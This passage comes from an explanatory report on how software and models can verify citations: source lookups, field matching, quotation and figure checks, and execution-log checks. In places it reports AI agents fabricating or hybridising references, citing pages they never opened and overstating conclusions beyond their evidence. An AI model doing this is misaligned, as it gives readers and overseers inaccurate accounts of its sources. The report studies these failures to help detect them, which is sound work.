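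In another case, a citation turned a description into advice. *What about N?* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2011) reviewed 220 papers to find out how many focus groups health researchers conduct and how they explain the number. The number ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. A later article reported holding three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited the review, which had recommended no number. According to Liu and colleagues, Carlsen and Glenton later examined 205 articles that referred to their review and found this kind of misreading in 50.7% of them.

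A rule can confirm that the review exists and discusses the number of focus groups. Searching the review for "recommend" would help little, because a review of research methods may well discuss other people's recommendations. Liu and colleagues classify the case as "over-specific", which fits awkwardly because a recommendation is not a narrower version of a description. None of their nine types obviously covers a change from what researchers do to what they should do.

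### Giving the exact questions to software

*Stop asking large language models to verify large language models*, a July 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site, argues for using rules to check whatever rules can settle and models only for the rest. A model that checks another model's citations may misread the source or share the other model's assumptions, so the two may agree and both be wrong. According to the post, there is no reason to accept this risk for questions with exact answers, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the document or whether a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) resolves.

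In the proposed design, software first checks that the source exists, that its details match the citation, that no retraction database lists it and that any quoted words occur in it. A model then judges only whether a particular passage supports a particular claim. People decide the disputed cases and those with serious consequences. If a lookup fails, the software can return "unresolved" instead of "verified" or "rejected".

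Some checkers already divide the work in roughly this way. Nguyen and Bagci's rule is to "decide in code whatever code can decide". *CiteAnchor* (2026), which checks whether references are genuine, used fixed rules to make the final decision on 2,692 of 3,356 citations (80%) and a model to judge the remaining 664. The post assigns this check to software, but a fifth of the citations needed a model.

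The post's experiment is weak evidence for the plan. It tested a program that gave each source a score of 100 and subtracted penalties for features such as age, a suspicious web domain or the vocabulary of conspiracy theories. In a simulation with about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated sources, the program rejected 19 of the fabricated ones and none of the genuine ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 37%. But it did not look up whether the sources existed or compare quotations with documents, which the post lists as future improvements. The result is therefore evidence about a crude filter for disreputable sources, and very little evidence about the checks that the post recommends. The log did record why each fabricated source had passed, which is one advantage of using rules.

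The larger difficulty is that a software check can be exact and still test something slightly different from what we want to know. A program can establish that a database returned no record, while we want to know whether the work exists. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, the first existence check overstated the number of fabricated citations more than tenfold because it treated temporary refusals from a busy database as missing records. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports 75% agreement for its own rules on 100 citations.

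Quotation checks have the same problem. In Nguyen and Bagci's system, exact quotes from conference papers failed because the text extracted from the PDFs contained joined letters and line-break hyphens, so the strings did not match.

An "unresolved" label helps when a lookup fails, but not when a citation wrongly passes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* sends a citation to a model only if the automatic lookup fails to confirm it, and accepts the rest without further review. The lookup had worked on earlier data but failed on the new collection, and the model could not correct the mistakes because it never received the wrongly accepted citations. Sending every citation to the model would avoid this problem but lose some of the savings that motivated dividing the work.

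A check can also combine a model with a rule. Nguyen and Bagci had people read five finished papers, and the readers found five sentences that claimed more than the research had tested. One paper drew a conclusion about "linear classifiers" after testing only one type. A model then listed broader terms that each paper's tests did not support, and a rule searched for sentences that used them. The rule caught two of the five sentences and also flagged 12 of the 173 that the readers had accepted. A model judge with the same kind of list caught four and wrongly flagged 21. About one in seven of the rule's flags was correct, compared with about one in six of the model's. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the method after seeing the readers' labels, so both would probably do worse on new papers.

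## Checking that the source exists and is correctly identified

A checker usually starts with the reference itself, because there is no point in comparing a claim with a source that does not exist.

Software first has to parse the reference, splitting it into authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifier. Reference styles vary so much that some checkers use a language model for this. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a study of references in computing education, used a small one. If the parser mistakes part of the venue for the title, the later search will probably fail even when the work is genuine.

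Next, the software looks up the identifier or link. A DOI, or the number that the biomedical index PubMed assigns to each article, leads to a single record. For a web page, the software requests the address and checks whether the server returns a page or an error.

A working identifier may still belong to a different publication, so software also searches for the title in several databases, as none is complete. Common choices are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large indexes of research. The software then compares each field of the best match with the reference, allowing for harmless differences such as "et al." in place of a full list of authors. If a link is dead, the software can search a web archive for an old copy of the page. If the work is genuine, it can search for it in a register of retractions.

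### Requiring every field to match

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, propose a strict rule for combining these comparisons:

S = T × A × U × V × Y

The letters on the right stand for the title, the authors, the URL or other identifier, the venue and the year. Each is 1 if the field is consistent with the database record and 0 if it isn't. The rule labels the reference fake if any field is inconsistent, which makes the product 0, or if no record exists.

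A citation can be consistent with its source without matching it in every detail. An academic title must have the same words, but capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens can differ. Authors can be in any order, and initials can replace given names. The venue can be abbreviated, and the year can differ by up to two if a preprint later became a published article.

The rule is most useful for hybrid references, which attach false details to a real work. Denny and colleagues found one that credits a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. All three are prominent researchers in the field, but none of them wrote the paper.

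| Field | What the reference gives | Comparison with the record | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with its subtitle | Same words | 1 |
| Authors | Weintrop, Krishnamurthi, Fox | None of them is an author | 0 |
| Identifier | A DOI | Leads to this paper | 1 |
| Venue | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | Same conference | 1 |
| Year | 2023 | Same year | 1 |

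The product is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the rule labels the reference fake. A program that checked only the title and DOI would have passed it. "Fake" is a harsh label for a reference that still leads the reader to a real paper, so a useful checker would also report which field failed.

In practice, Shi and colleagues' system has a language model apply the rule, with instructions that are looser than the formula. The model is supposed to accept a reference if the title and authors match, and it isn't given the identifier to compare. If it followed these instructions literally, it would accept any reference in which only the venue, year or identifier was wrong. The test set contains 500 of these among its 2,500 fakes, yet the system missed only 72 fakes. The model must therefore have rejected most of the 500 for reasons outside its written decision rule. A pass from this system doesn't guarantee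 that all five fields matched.

The system also stores references it has already verified, and accepts a new one without further search if its similarity score with a stored one exceeds 0.92. A hybrid that differs from a verified reference by a single author might well score that high.

### What exact matching can settle

Comparing fields is much easier when the software already has the right record. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for each paper's full details in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The researchers had already collected the correct details, including separate records for preprints and published versions. They then used fixed rules to standardize each field, for example by removing accents and looking up variants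 of journal names, and to compare it with those records.

These rules settled 94.1% of the 25,137 fields, but only by labelling them correct, missing or not applicable. The share was that high because most fields were either right or blank. The remaining 1,472 fields contained values that did not match, and a model judge decided whether each value was partly right, came from another paper or was invented. A person relabelled a sample of 521 of these fields and agreed with the judge on 80.4% (a kappa of 0.67).

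A checker that only flags mismatches doesn't need this classification, because it can flag them all. But the judge rated more than half of the mismatches partly correct, so many flags would be for small differences, such as the formatting of a title.

How strictly a check compares authors also affects which references pass. Rao and Callison-Burch's rules compared only the first author's surname, and 90.7% of the models' entries passed. Requiring every surname to match reduced this to 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that failed only the stricter test, 23% had largely different authors and another 27% failed because of formatting, such as accents or the position of a prefix in a surname. The stricter test therefore catches hybrids that the lenient one passes because the first author is real, but it also flags some correct references.

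Software can also use the database record to correct a reference. When Rao and Callison-Burch's program fetched the record and prompted the model to revise its entry, the share of entries with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

### Misses and false alarms

Existing checkers do much worse when they have to find the record themselves. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references. They had already checked the references by hand and judged 71 genuine and 33 fabricated or otherwise faulty. The precision figures below are calculated from their counts.

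| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

Even the most precise tool was wrong in about half of its flags, although nearly a third of the references were faulty. Badalova and Mayr blame these false flags on errors in extracting references from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. The sample is too small to rank the tools, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references.

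Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that untidy references cause many of the false alarms. Their first test set mixed 3,586 genuine references, taken from clean database records, with 2,500 fakes made by editing real references. GPTZero, a commercial checker, missed 691 of the fakes (28%) and flagged 17% of the genuine references as fake. On a second set, collected from real manuscripts, it again missed 28% of the fakes but flagged 47% of the genuine references. The model GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the first set and 48% of those in the second.

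Each of the 2,500 fake references keeps some details of a real work, and GPTZero missed 691 of them. The company has not published its method, so we can't tell whether the tool failed to find the right records or found them and failed to detect the differences.

Shi and colleagues' own system wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references from real manuscripts and caught 95% of the fakes. About one in seven references in that set was fake. If only 20 in every 1,000 references were fake, then at the same error rates only about one in four flagged references would be fake.

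Denny and colleagues followed up references that software had flagged when comparing computing education papers' references with the records of their publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). After the researchers removed cases where the software had matched a reference to the wrong work, 828 references remained whose listed authors seemed to differ from the record.

| What the researchers found | References |
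|---|---|
| The ACM's data were wrong and the printed reference was correct | 229 |
| The authors were wrong, incomplete or out of order | 225 |
| The reference was a valid variant | 188 |
| The reference was to a working group or committee report, which people cite in many forms | 150 |
| The reference contained a typing error or other human slip | 22 |
| The reference used an unusual form of "et al." | 14 |

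In one of the database errors, the surname "Chesñevar" appeared as "Ches nevar" in the ACM's file. Most of the genuine author errors were omissions, which people can easily make without a language model.

The researchers searched by hand for the 225 references with author errors and another 239 whose titles Semantic Scholar could not match (464 serious candidates in total). They confirmed 30 as hallucinated, 13 of them entirely invented and 17 hybrids. This is a minimum, because they required clear evidence of false details and did not follow up every unmatched reference.

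A title search can expose the 13 invented works but not the 17 hybrids, whose titles are real. Catching the hybrids requires comparing authors, a check that also produced most of the false leads. All 17 listed invented or wrong authors, but seven also listed at least one correct author, so a rule that accepts any matching surname would pass those seven.

A checker can report hybrids separately so that the reader knows what to look for. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested such a tool on the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations that Ansari had classified. The tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinations and 28 as partial matches, close to Ansari's split. Because all 100 were fake, the test could not measure how often the tool flags real citations as fake.

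### Why "not found" does not prove "does not exist"

A search for a real paper can fail because the database doesn't cover it or hasn't added it yet, or because the software parsed the title badly. The papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's study were all real, but 11.1% of the lookups that models made for them returned nothing. The rate was 2.8% in quantum computing and 18.2% in AI, where many papers appear first as preprints or at workshops. Some of the models' queries may also have been faulty.

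Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first title search left 4.9% of the references unmatched. They inspected many of these by hand and found that usually the source was not an academic work or the software had extracted the title wrongly. Using a language model to remove the non-academic sources and correct the titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, so about two-thirds of the original "not found" results were artefacts of the method. A final search of Google Scholar resolved some of the rest.

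Some references still had no match, but this was also true before people used language models to write papers. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier rate to ordinary errors and unindexed works, and only the excess over it to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

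This method estimates how many references are fake but does not identify which ones. Someone checking a single report has no baseline to subtract and needs to know whether each unmatched reference is fake. A failed search justifies at most a closer look at the reference, which is how Denny and colleagues used it.

A positive result can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This helps with obscure works available only in print, but it would also accept an invented reference that authors had copied from one another. Shi and colleagues tell their model to reject a work if the only evidence for it is another paper's reference list. This excludes copied inventions but may also exclude some of the obscure works.

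### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of the references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. The papers date from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and come from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit that used software to check references. The software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and measured how closely the record matched the reference. Mismatches went through filters designed to remove false alarms. The software then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining works. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if none of them had the work, and as an error if the work existed under a different identifier.

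According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, such as informally shortened titles, so the process was not purely rule-based. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

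The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in early 2026 it was one in 277.

The team estimated their system's precision at 91%, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged were fabricated. But Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that they did not estimate recall, so we don't know how many fabrications the system missed. They also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and about 28 million of the 125.6 million references were not checked. This exclusion probably hides many fabrications, because an invented work has no identifier of its own, and the audit could normally catch one only if the reference carried another work's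 identifier.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the audit by Topaz and colleagues missed many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess of unmatched references in PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, less than a twentieth as many. Some of the excess may be real works missing from Zhao and colleagues' databases, and the two samples of papers differ. Even so, the audit's count of 4,046 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

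Both studies found a steep rise in fake references from mid-2024. This trend is more reliable than the estimates of how common fakes are, since a system that misses a similar share of them each year will still show whether they are becoming more common. Neither study can show that a language model produced any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause.

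### Links

AI agents often cite web pages by address instead of giving full bibliographic details. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tests such links by requesting each address. If the request fails, a program looks for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In this study, a dead link counts as stale if the archive has a copy, and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

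Across ten commercial models and agents, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% of all links were hallucinated by this definition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates. OpenAI's deep research agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its links, and most of its dead links were stale. All ten systems have since been superseded, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

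The archive test has the same weakness as a title search. The Wayback Machine has no copy of a page it never visited, so some of the "hallucinated" links may once have worked. Server responses can also mislead, because many publishers' sites refuse automated requests. The researchers therefore did not count refusals as dead links, and when they retried a sample of them in a real browser, 99.7% of the addresses belonged to working sites. They also counted GPT-5.1's 15,273 links to the discussion site Reddit as live after some spot checks. Counting them as dead would have raised that model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

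The researchers then gave three models a link-checking tool to use while answering 435 questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is a large improvement, but "under 1%" is somewhat optimistic. That figure leaves out links whose status the tool could not determine, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. In a browser check of 600 such links from the models' earlier answers, 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, about another 2% of GPT-5.1's links would be dead. The study's breakdown also lists 1.8% of that model's links as likely hallucinated, three times the headline figure, though it may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.

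A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. A live link shows that a page exists, but the page may not support the claim.

### Retractions

Once software has identified a genuine work, it can look the work up in a register such as the Retraction Watch Database. A match means that the journal has withdrawn the article, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the article is sound.

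An agent could cite almost any of the papers that the Lancet audit identified and still pass a retraction check. According to a 2026 statement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers when the team checked. One of them had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

Some of these papers may never appear in a register, because experts disagree about whether a fabricated reference justifies a retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains a fabricated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

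## Checking quoted words and figures against the source text

Once a checker has the right source, it can search the text for the words and figures the report quotes. The search covers only the saved text, which often differs from what a reader sees on the page.

### Searching for a quotation

Suppose a report quotes the invented melatonin article as stating, "Nurses who took melatonin fell asleep 9 minutes sooner". Software can check the quotation in five steps:

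1. Get the full text of the article and save a copy.
2. Normalise the quotation and the article in the same way: ignore capitals, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there into fragments.
4. Search the article for the quotation, or for the fragments in their original order.
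5. Record the position of each match, so that a person can read the surrounding text.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar rules to 14 models. The models had to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation. Normalisation made a large difference for some models. 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines character for character, but 69.0% passed once the rules allowed for formatting and ellipses. For Claude Opus 5, a larger model, the figures were 99.5% and 100%.

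Accurate quotations are more likely to fail the check when the source is a PDF, as some did in Nguyen and Bagci's system. Suppose a line break in the melatonin article splits "melatonin" into "mela-" and "tonin". Step 2 turns the line break into a space, leaving "mela- tonin", so a search for "melatonin" fails. Deleting every hyphen at the end of a line would fix this, but it would also turn "placebo-controlled" into "placebocontrolled" wherever a line broke after the hyphen. Deleting all hyphens and spaces from both the quotation and the source handles both cases. Imran and Solanky (2026) use a similar last resort in *ResearchQA*, a test of how well models answer questions about scientific papers. If their program can't find the normalised quotation, it removes all the spaces and searches again.

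Even so, 83.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed in Imran and Solanky's test, compared with 97.4% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues searched the same plain text they had given the model. Imran and Solanky gave PDFs to the models that could read them, then searched text that separate software had extracted from the PDFs. Some accurate quotations may therefore have failed because the software garbled the source text. The two tests also used different questions and sources, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the PDFs.

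Deliberate changes to a quotation cause false alarms too. A lawyer who begins a sentence with words from the middle of a judge's sentence may write "[W]here Congress explicitly enumerates certain exceptions", using brackets to mark the new capital. The string "[W]here" does not occur in the judgment. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, therefore tells its checkers to leave the altered word out of the search.

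A looser match avoids many of these false alarms but lets through changes that matter. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges a paper's originality by comparing it with earlier work. The system accepts a quotation if its confidence score exceeds 0.6, and the score counts a stretch of text as matching if at least 60% of its words and punctuation marks match. Dropping "not" from a twenty-word sentence leaves 95% of the words in place. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, would be looser still. Imran and Solanky rejected that method because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

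A quotation can also match its source exactly and still mislead. Suppose the melatonin article contains the sentence "Melatonin shortened the time to fall asleep, but only in nurses who had worked three nights in a row." The words before the comma, quoted alone, would pass every version of the test. An ellipsis can even reverse the meaning. If the original sentence is "Taking melatonin did not reduce errors on the ward," a report could quote it as "Taking melatonin did ... reduce errors on the ward". Both fragments occur in the right order, so the quotation satisfies Zhang and colleagues' rule for ellipses, which requires at least two fragments of ten characters or more.

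Software could flag any quotation that leaves out a "not", "but" or "only" from its source sentence. Many such cuts are harmless, so someone would still have to read the full sentence, which they can find quickly using the quotation's recorded position.

### Copying the passage from the source

Software can also prevent misquotation by copying the words directly from the source. An early example is GopherCite, a language model from DeepMind that answers a question and then quotes a web page as evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to write the answer, the page's title and the quotation in a fixed format. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that exactly matches a passage on the page. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted word for word only about 75% of the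 time after its first round of training.

In Menick and colleagues' GopherCite system, software ensured that each quotation was exact, and human raters decided whether it supported the answer. Raters found 80% of the best versions' answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of their answers to questions that asked for an explanation. An earlier model, which was given only a few examples of the task, scored 21% on the explanation questions even though its quotations also had to be exact, so exact quotation did little to ensure good support. In one failure, GopherCite gave a date for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem, but the lines it quoted contain no date.

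The model also writes its answer before it chooses the quotation, so the quotation might not reflect why it gave that answer, as Menick and colleagues acknowledge.

AI companies now offer similar features to developers. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one in which the software first splits each document into sentences. The company's model, Claude, then outputs citations in a standard format, which the software converts into the cited text and its location. For plain text, the location is a range of characters. In a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a citation for the colour of grass starts at character 0 and ends just before character 20. For a PDF, the location is only a range of pages, and the feature can't cite a scan without extractable text.

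Quoting whole sentences prevents some misleading cuts. A quotation from the melatonin article could not stop before "but only in nurses who had worked three nights in a row", though it could still leave out a qualification in the next sentence.

A 2025 version of the documentation for Anthropic's citations feature states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the feature also never cites a document or location that the developer did not supply. These guarantees mean that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the sentence, and the documented process includes no separate test of support. The feature also doesn't guarantee a citation for every item, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data from a document to check that each value has one. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but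 Not Verified*, similarly note that such features help models generate citations but do not evaluate them.

### Matching a figure to the source

Reports paraphrase more often than they quote, but a paraphrase usually keeps the source's numbers. To check a number, software first extracts its value, its unit and the quantity it measures. From "melatonin helps adults fall asleep nine minutes faster", it should extract 9, minutes, and the reduction in the time it takes to fall asleep. It then looks for a matching figure in the source.

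The software has to allow for rounding. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, wrote a rule for this to trace figures to an agent's own result files, and it works equally well for published sources. If the report gives a value *v* with *d* decimal places, a source value *u* matches when

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program matches a reported 23.4 to any source value from 23.35 to 23.45. If the report gives a percentage, the program also compares it with the source value multiplied by 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. The program skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and values with only one significant digit, which match too many unrelated numbers. It would therefore skip both the nine minutes and the "42 patients" that De Lacey and colleagues found.

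The last step is to decide which of the source's figures the report means. Suppose the melatonin article also contains these results:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 23.4 minutes | Average time to fall asleep, melatonin group |
| 32.4 minutes | Average time to fall asleep, placebo group |
| 22.8 minutes | Average time to fall asleep, placebo group, nurses under 30 |
| 23% | Nurses who left the trial early |

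A report states, "Nurses who took the placebo fell asleep in 23 minutes on average." Three of the four figures in the source match 23 after rounding. Requiring the unit to be minutes rules out 23%, and requiring the word "placebo" leaves only 22.8. The claim passes, but it is wrong, because 22.8 minutes is the average for one age group and the average for the whole placebo group was 32.4 minutes. To catch the error, the checker has to treat a sentence that mentions no age group as a claim about all the nurses, and so compare it with the second row instead of the third.

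Common values make it harder to choose the right match. In one agent's files, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 24 entries that matched a reported value of 0.1000, but none was the result the sentence described.

### Testing whether a number is possible

Some wrong numbers can be detected without the source. The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of people. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the reported average is 3.45. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.45 is 86.25. The nearest possible totals are 86 and 87, which give averages of 3.44 and 3.48. Neither rounds to 3.45, so the reported average is impossible.

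The rounding check matters because even a correct average, once rounded, may not multiply back to a whole number. If 30 answers add up to 103, the average rounds to 3.43, and 30 × 3.43 is 102.9.

With 25 people, only a quarter of all two-decimal values are possible averages, so GRIM would catch about three in four random errors. With 100 or more people it catches none, because every two-decimal value is possible. It also applies only to data in whole units, which excludes most measurements of time or weight.

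A program called statcheck does something similar for statistical tests. Researchers usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Software can recalculate the p-value from the other two. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck's four steps: convert the article to plain text, find results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculate each p-value, and compare it with the one in the article.

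This comparison also has to allow for rounding. In one example, the reported test statistic is 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom, and the reported p-value is below 0.05. Recalculating the p-value from 2.0 gives 0.055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded statistic could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. Statcheck could read 258,105 results, which came from 16,695 of the articles. Half of those articles contained at least one p-value that did not fit the other numbers reported for the same result. One in eight contained an error large enough to change whether a result counted as statistically significant.

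In 49 articles that researchers had already checked by hand, statcheck found 67.5% of the results and missed most of those in tables or in an unusual format. It flagged 7.2% of the p-values it read, while the researchers had flagged 4.3% of theirs. The rates differed partly because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, and partly because it did not recognise some legitimate statistical corrections.

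As Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, GRIM and statcheck test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other. Neither tests whether a report agrees with its source. An agent that copies an impossible average of 3.45 from an article has made no citation error, although a GRIM failure would be a good reason to distrust the article. If the article gives 3.44 and the agent writes 3.48, the incorrect figure passes GRIM, and only comparing it with the source can reveal the mistake.

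### Requiring a quotation for every claim

A developer can require an agent to attach a quotation to every claim, including those it paraphrases. Whoever judges whether the source supports a claim can then read a sentence or two instead of a whole article, or the 1,000-page textbook that Cumberledge had to search. Software can also flag any claim whose quotation is missing or inexact.

A quotation can match its source exactly without fully supporting the claim it is attached to. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims. A model judge, which agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample, rated only 37.1% of the claims as fully supported by their quotations. Two repeat runs gave about 43%. GPT-5 mini scored highest of the 14 models, at 78.3%.

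Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's other quotations only partly supported its claims. In one answer, it recommended talking to a pregnant patient about starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covers the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

The model had often read the missing evidence but failed to quote it. When the researchers had a model search the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. Most models also did better when told to support every point of a claim. A weak quotation is therefore a reason to look for a better one before rejecting the claim.

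Requiring quotations makes reports much longer. Claude Opus 5 wrote 658 claims averaging 240 characters and 1,065 quotations averaging 176, so the quotations took up about 19% more space than the claims. GPT-5.4's quotations, which fully supported 75.6% of its claims, took up about 38% more space than the claims. An interface can hide the quotations until a reader clicks to see them, but the report still contains them. Copyright law limits how much of a work anyone can reproduce without permission, which could be a problem for a report that relies heavily on a few sources.

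Other claims rest on several passages. George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out can be worked out from two dates, even if no single passage states it. A developer can allow several quotations per claim, but models don't always find them all. On questions that needed evidence from at least two parts of a paper, the models in Imran and Solanky's test cited an average of between 54% and 96% of the required sections, depending on the model.

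Some true claims have no convenient quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. A strict requirement to quote can also favour a false answer that is easier to support. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. The true answer would be hard to support with a quotation, because few web pages are likely to state that the drink does not make people grow wings.

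## Checking the report against the record of what the agent did

Readers of a journal article usually have to trust the authors' account of what they did. This is why Smith and Cumberledge called some citations impossible to substantiate. An AI agent leaves an execution record, which logs its searches, the pages it opened and the code it ran, and includes the files the code produced. Software can use this record to check whether the agent opened a page before citing it, whether an experiment ran, and which run produced a figure.

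### Whether the agent opened the page

The simplest check looks up each citation in the log. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes a system that learns where to search from an agent's past citations. The system keeps a cited document only if the document's identifier appears in the output of one of the agent's tools. Hirsch and colleagues apply the same rule to web addresses. Unlike a check that the source exists, this rule can catch a model citing a real article that it remembers from training but never retrieved during the run.

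A link can also appear in an agent's search results without the agent ever opening the page. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often agents cite such pages. They merged different addresses for the same paper, then searched each system's log for a request to open each cited link. These are the results for one set of research questions:

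| System | Links cited | Links opened |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 294 | 217 (74%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 611 | 169 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 496 | 95 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 34 (2%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,277 | 12 (1%) |
| DR Tulu | 1,082 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not given | No browsing log available |

In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is about a paragraph.

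The rates are a poor way to rank the systems because the logs record different things. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much text the Claude models had received from searches alone. QUEST has the highest rate, but a separate model reads each page and passes on only an extract. Page openings can be undercounted even when the log is detailed. OpenAI's search tool also opens pages inside other calls, so counting only the actions labelled as openings would have missed about three-quarters of the openings.

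An agent that reads only a snippet may miss a qualification further down the page. To test whether this matters, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with access to the full text of every cited document. A model judge then rated how far each main conclusion went beyond the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell only from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers also told the models to keep their conclusions within the evidence, the share fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet 5.

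An unopened page is therefore a reason to check a claim more closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. A snippet from the melatonin article could easily contain the sentence about nine minutes. If the log's timestamps show that the agent opened the article only after writing the sentence, the full article can't have been the source of the sentence in that run, though the agent may have used it to check the sentence afterward.

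### Whether the experiment ran

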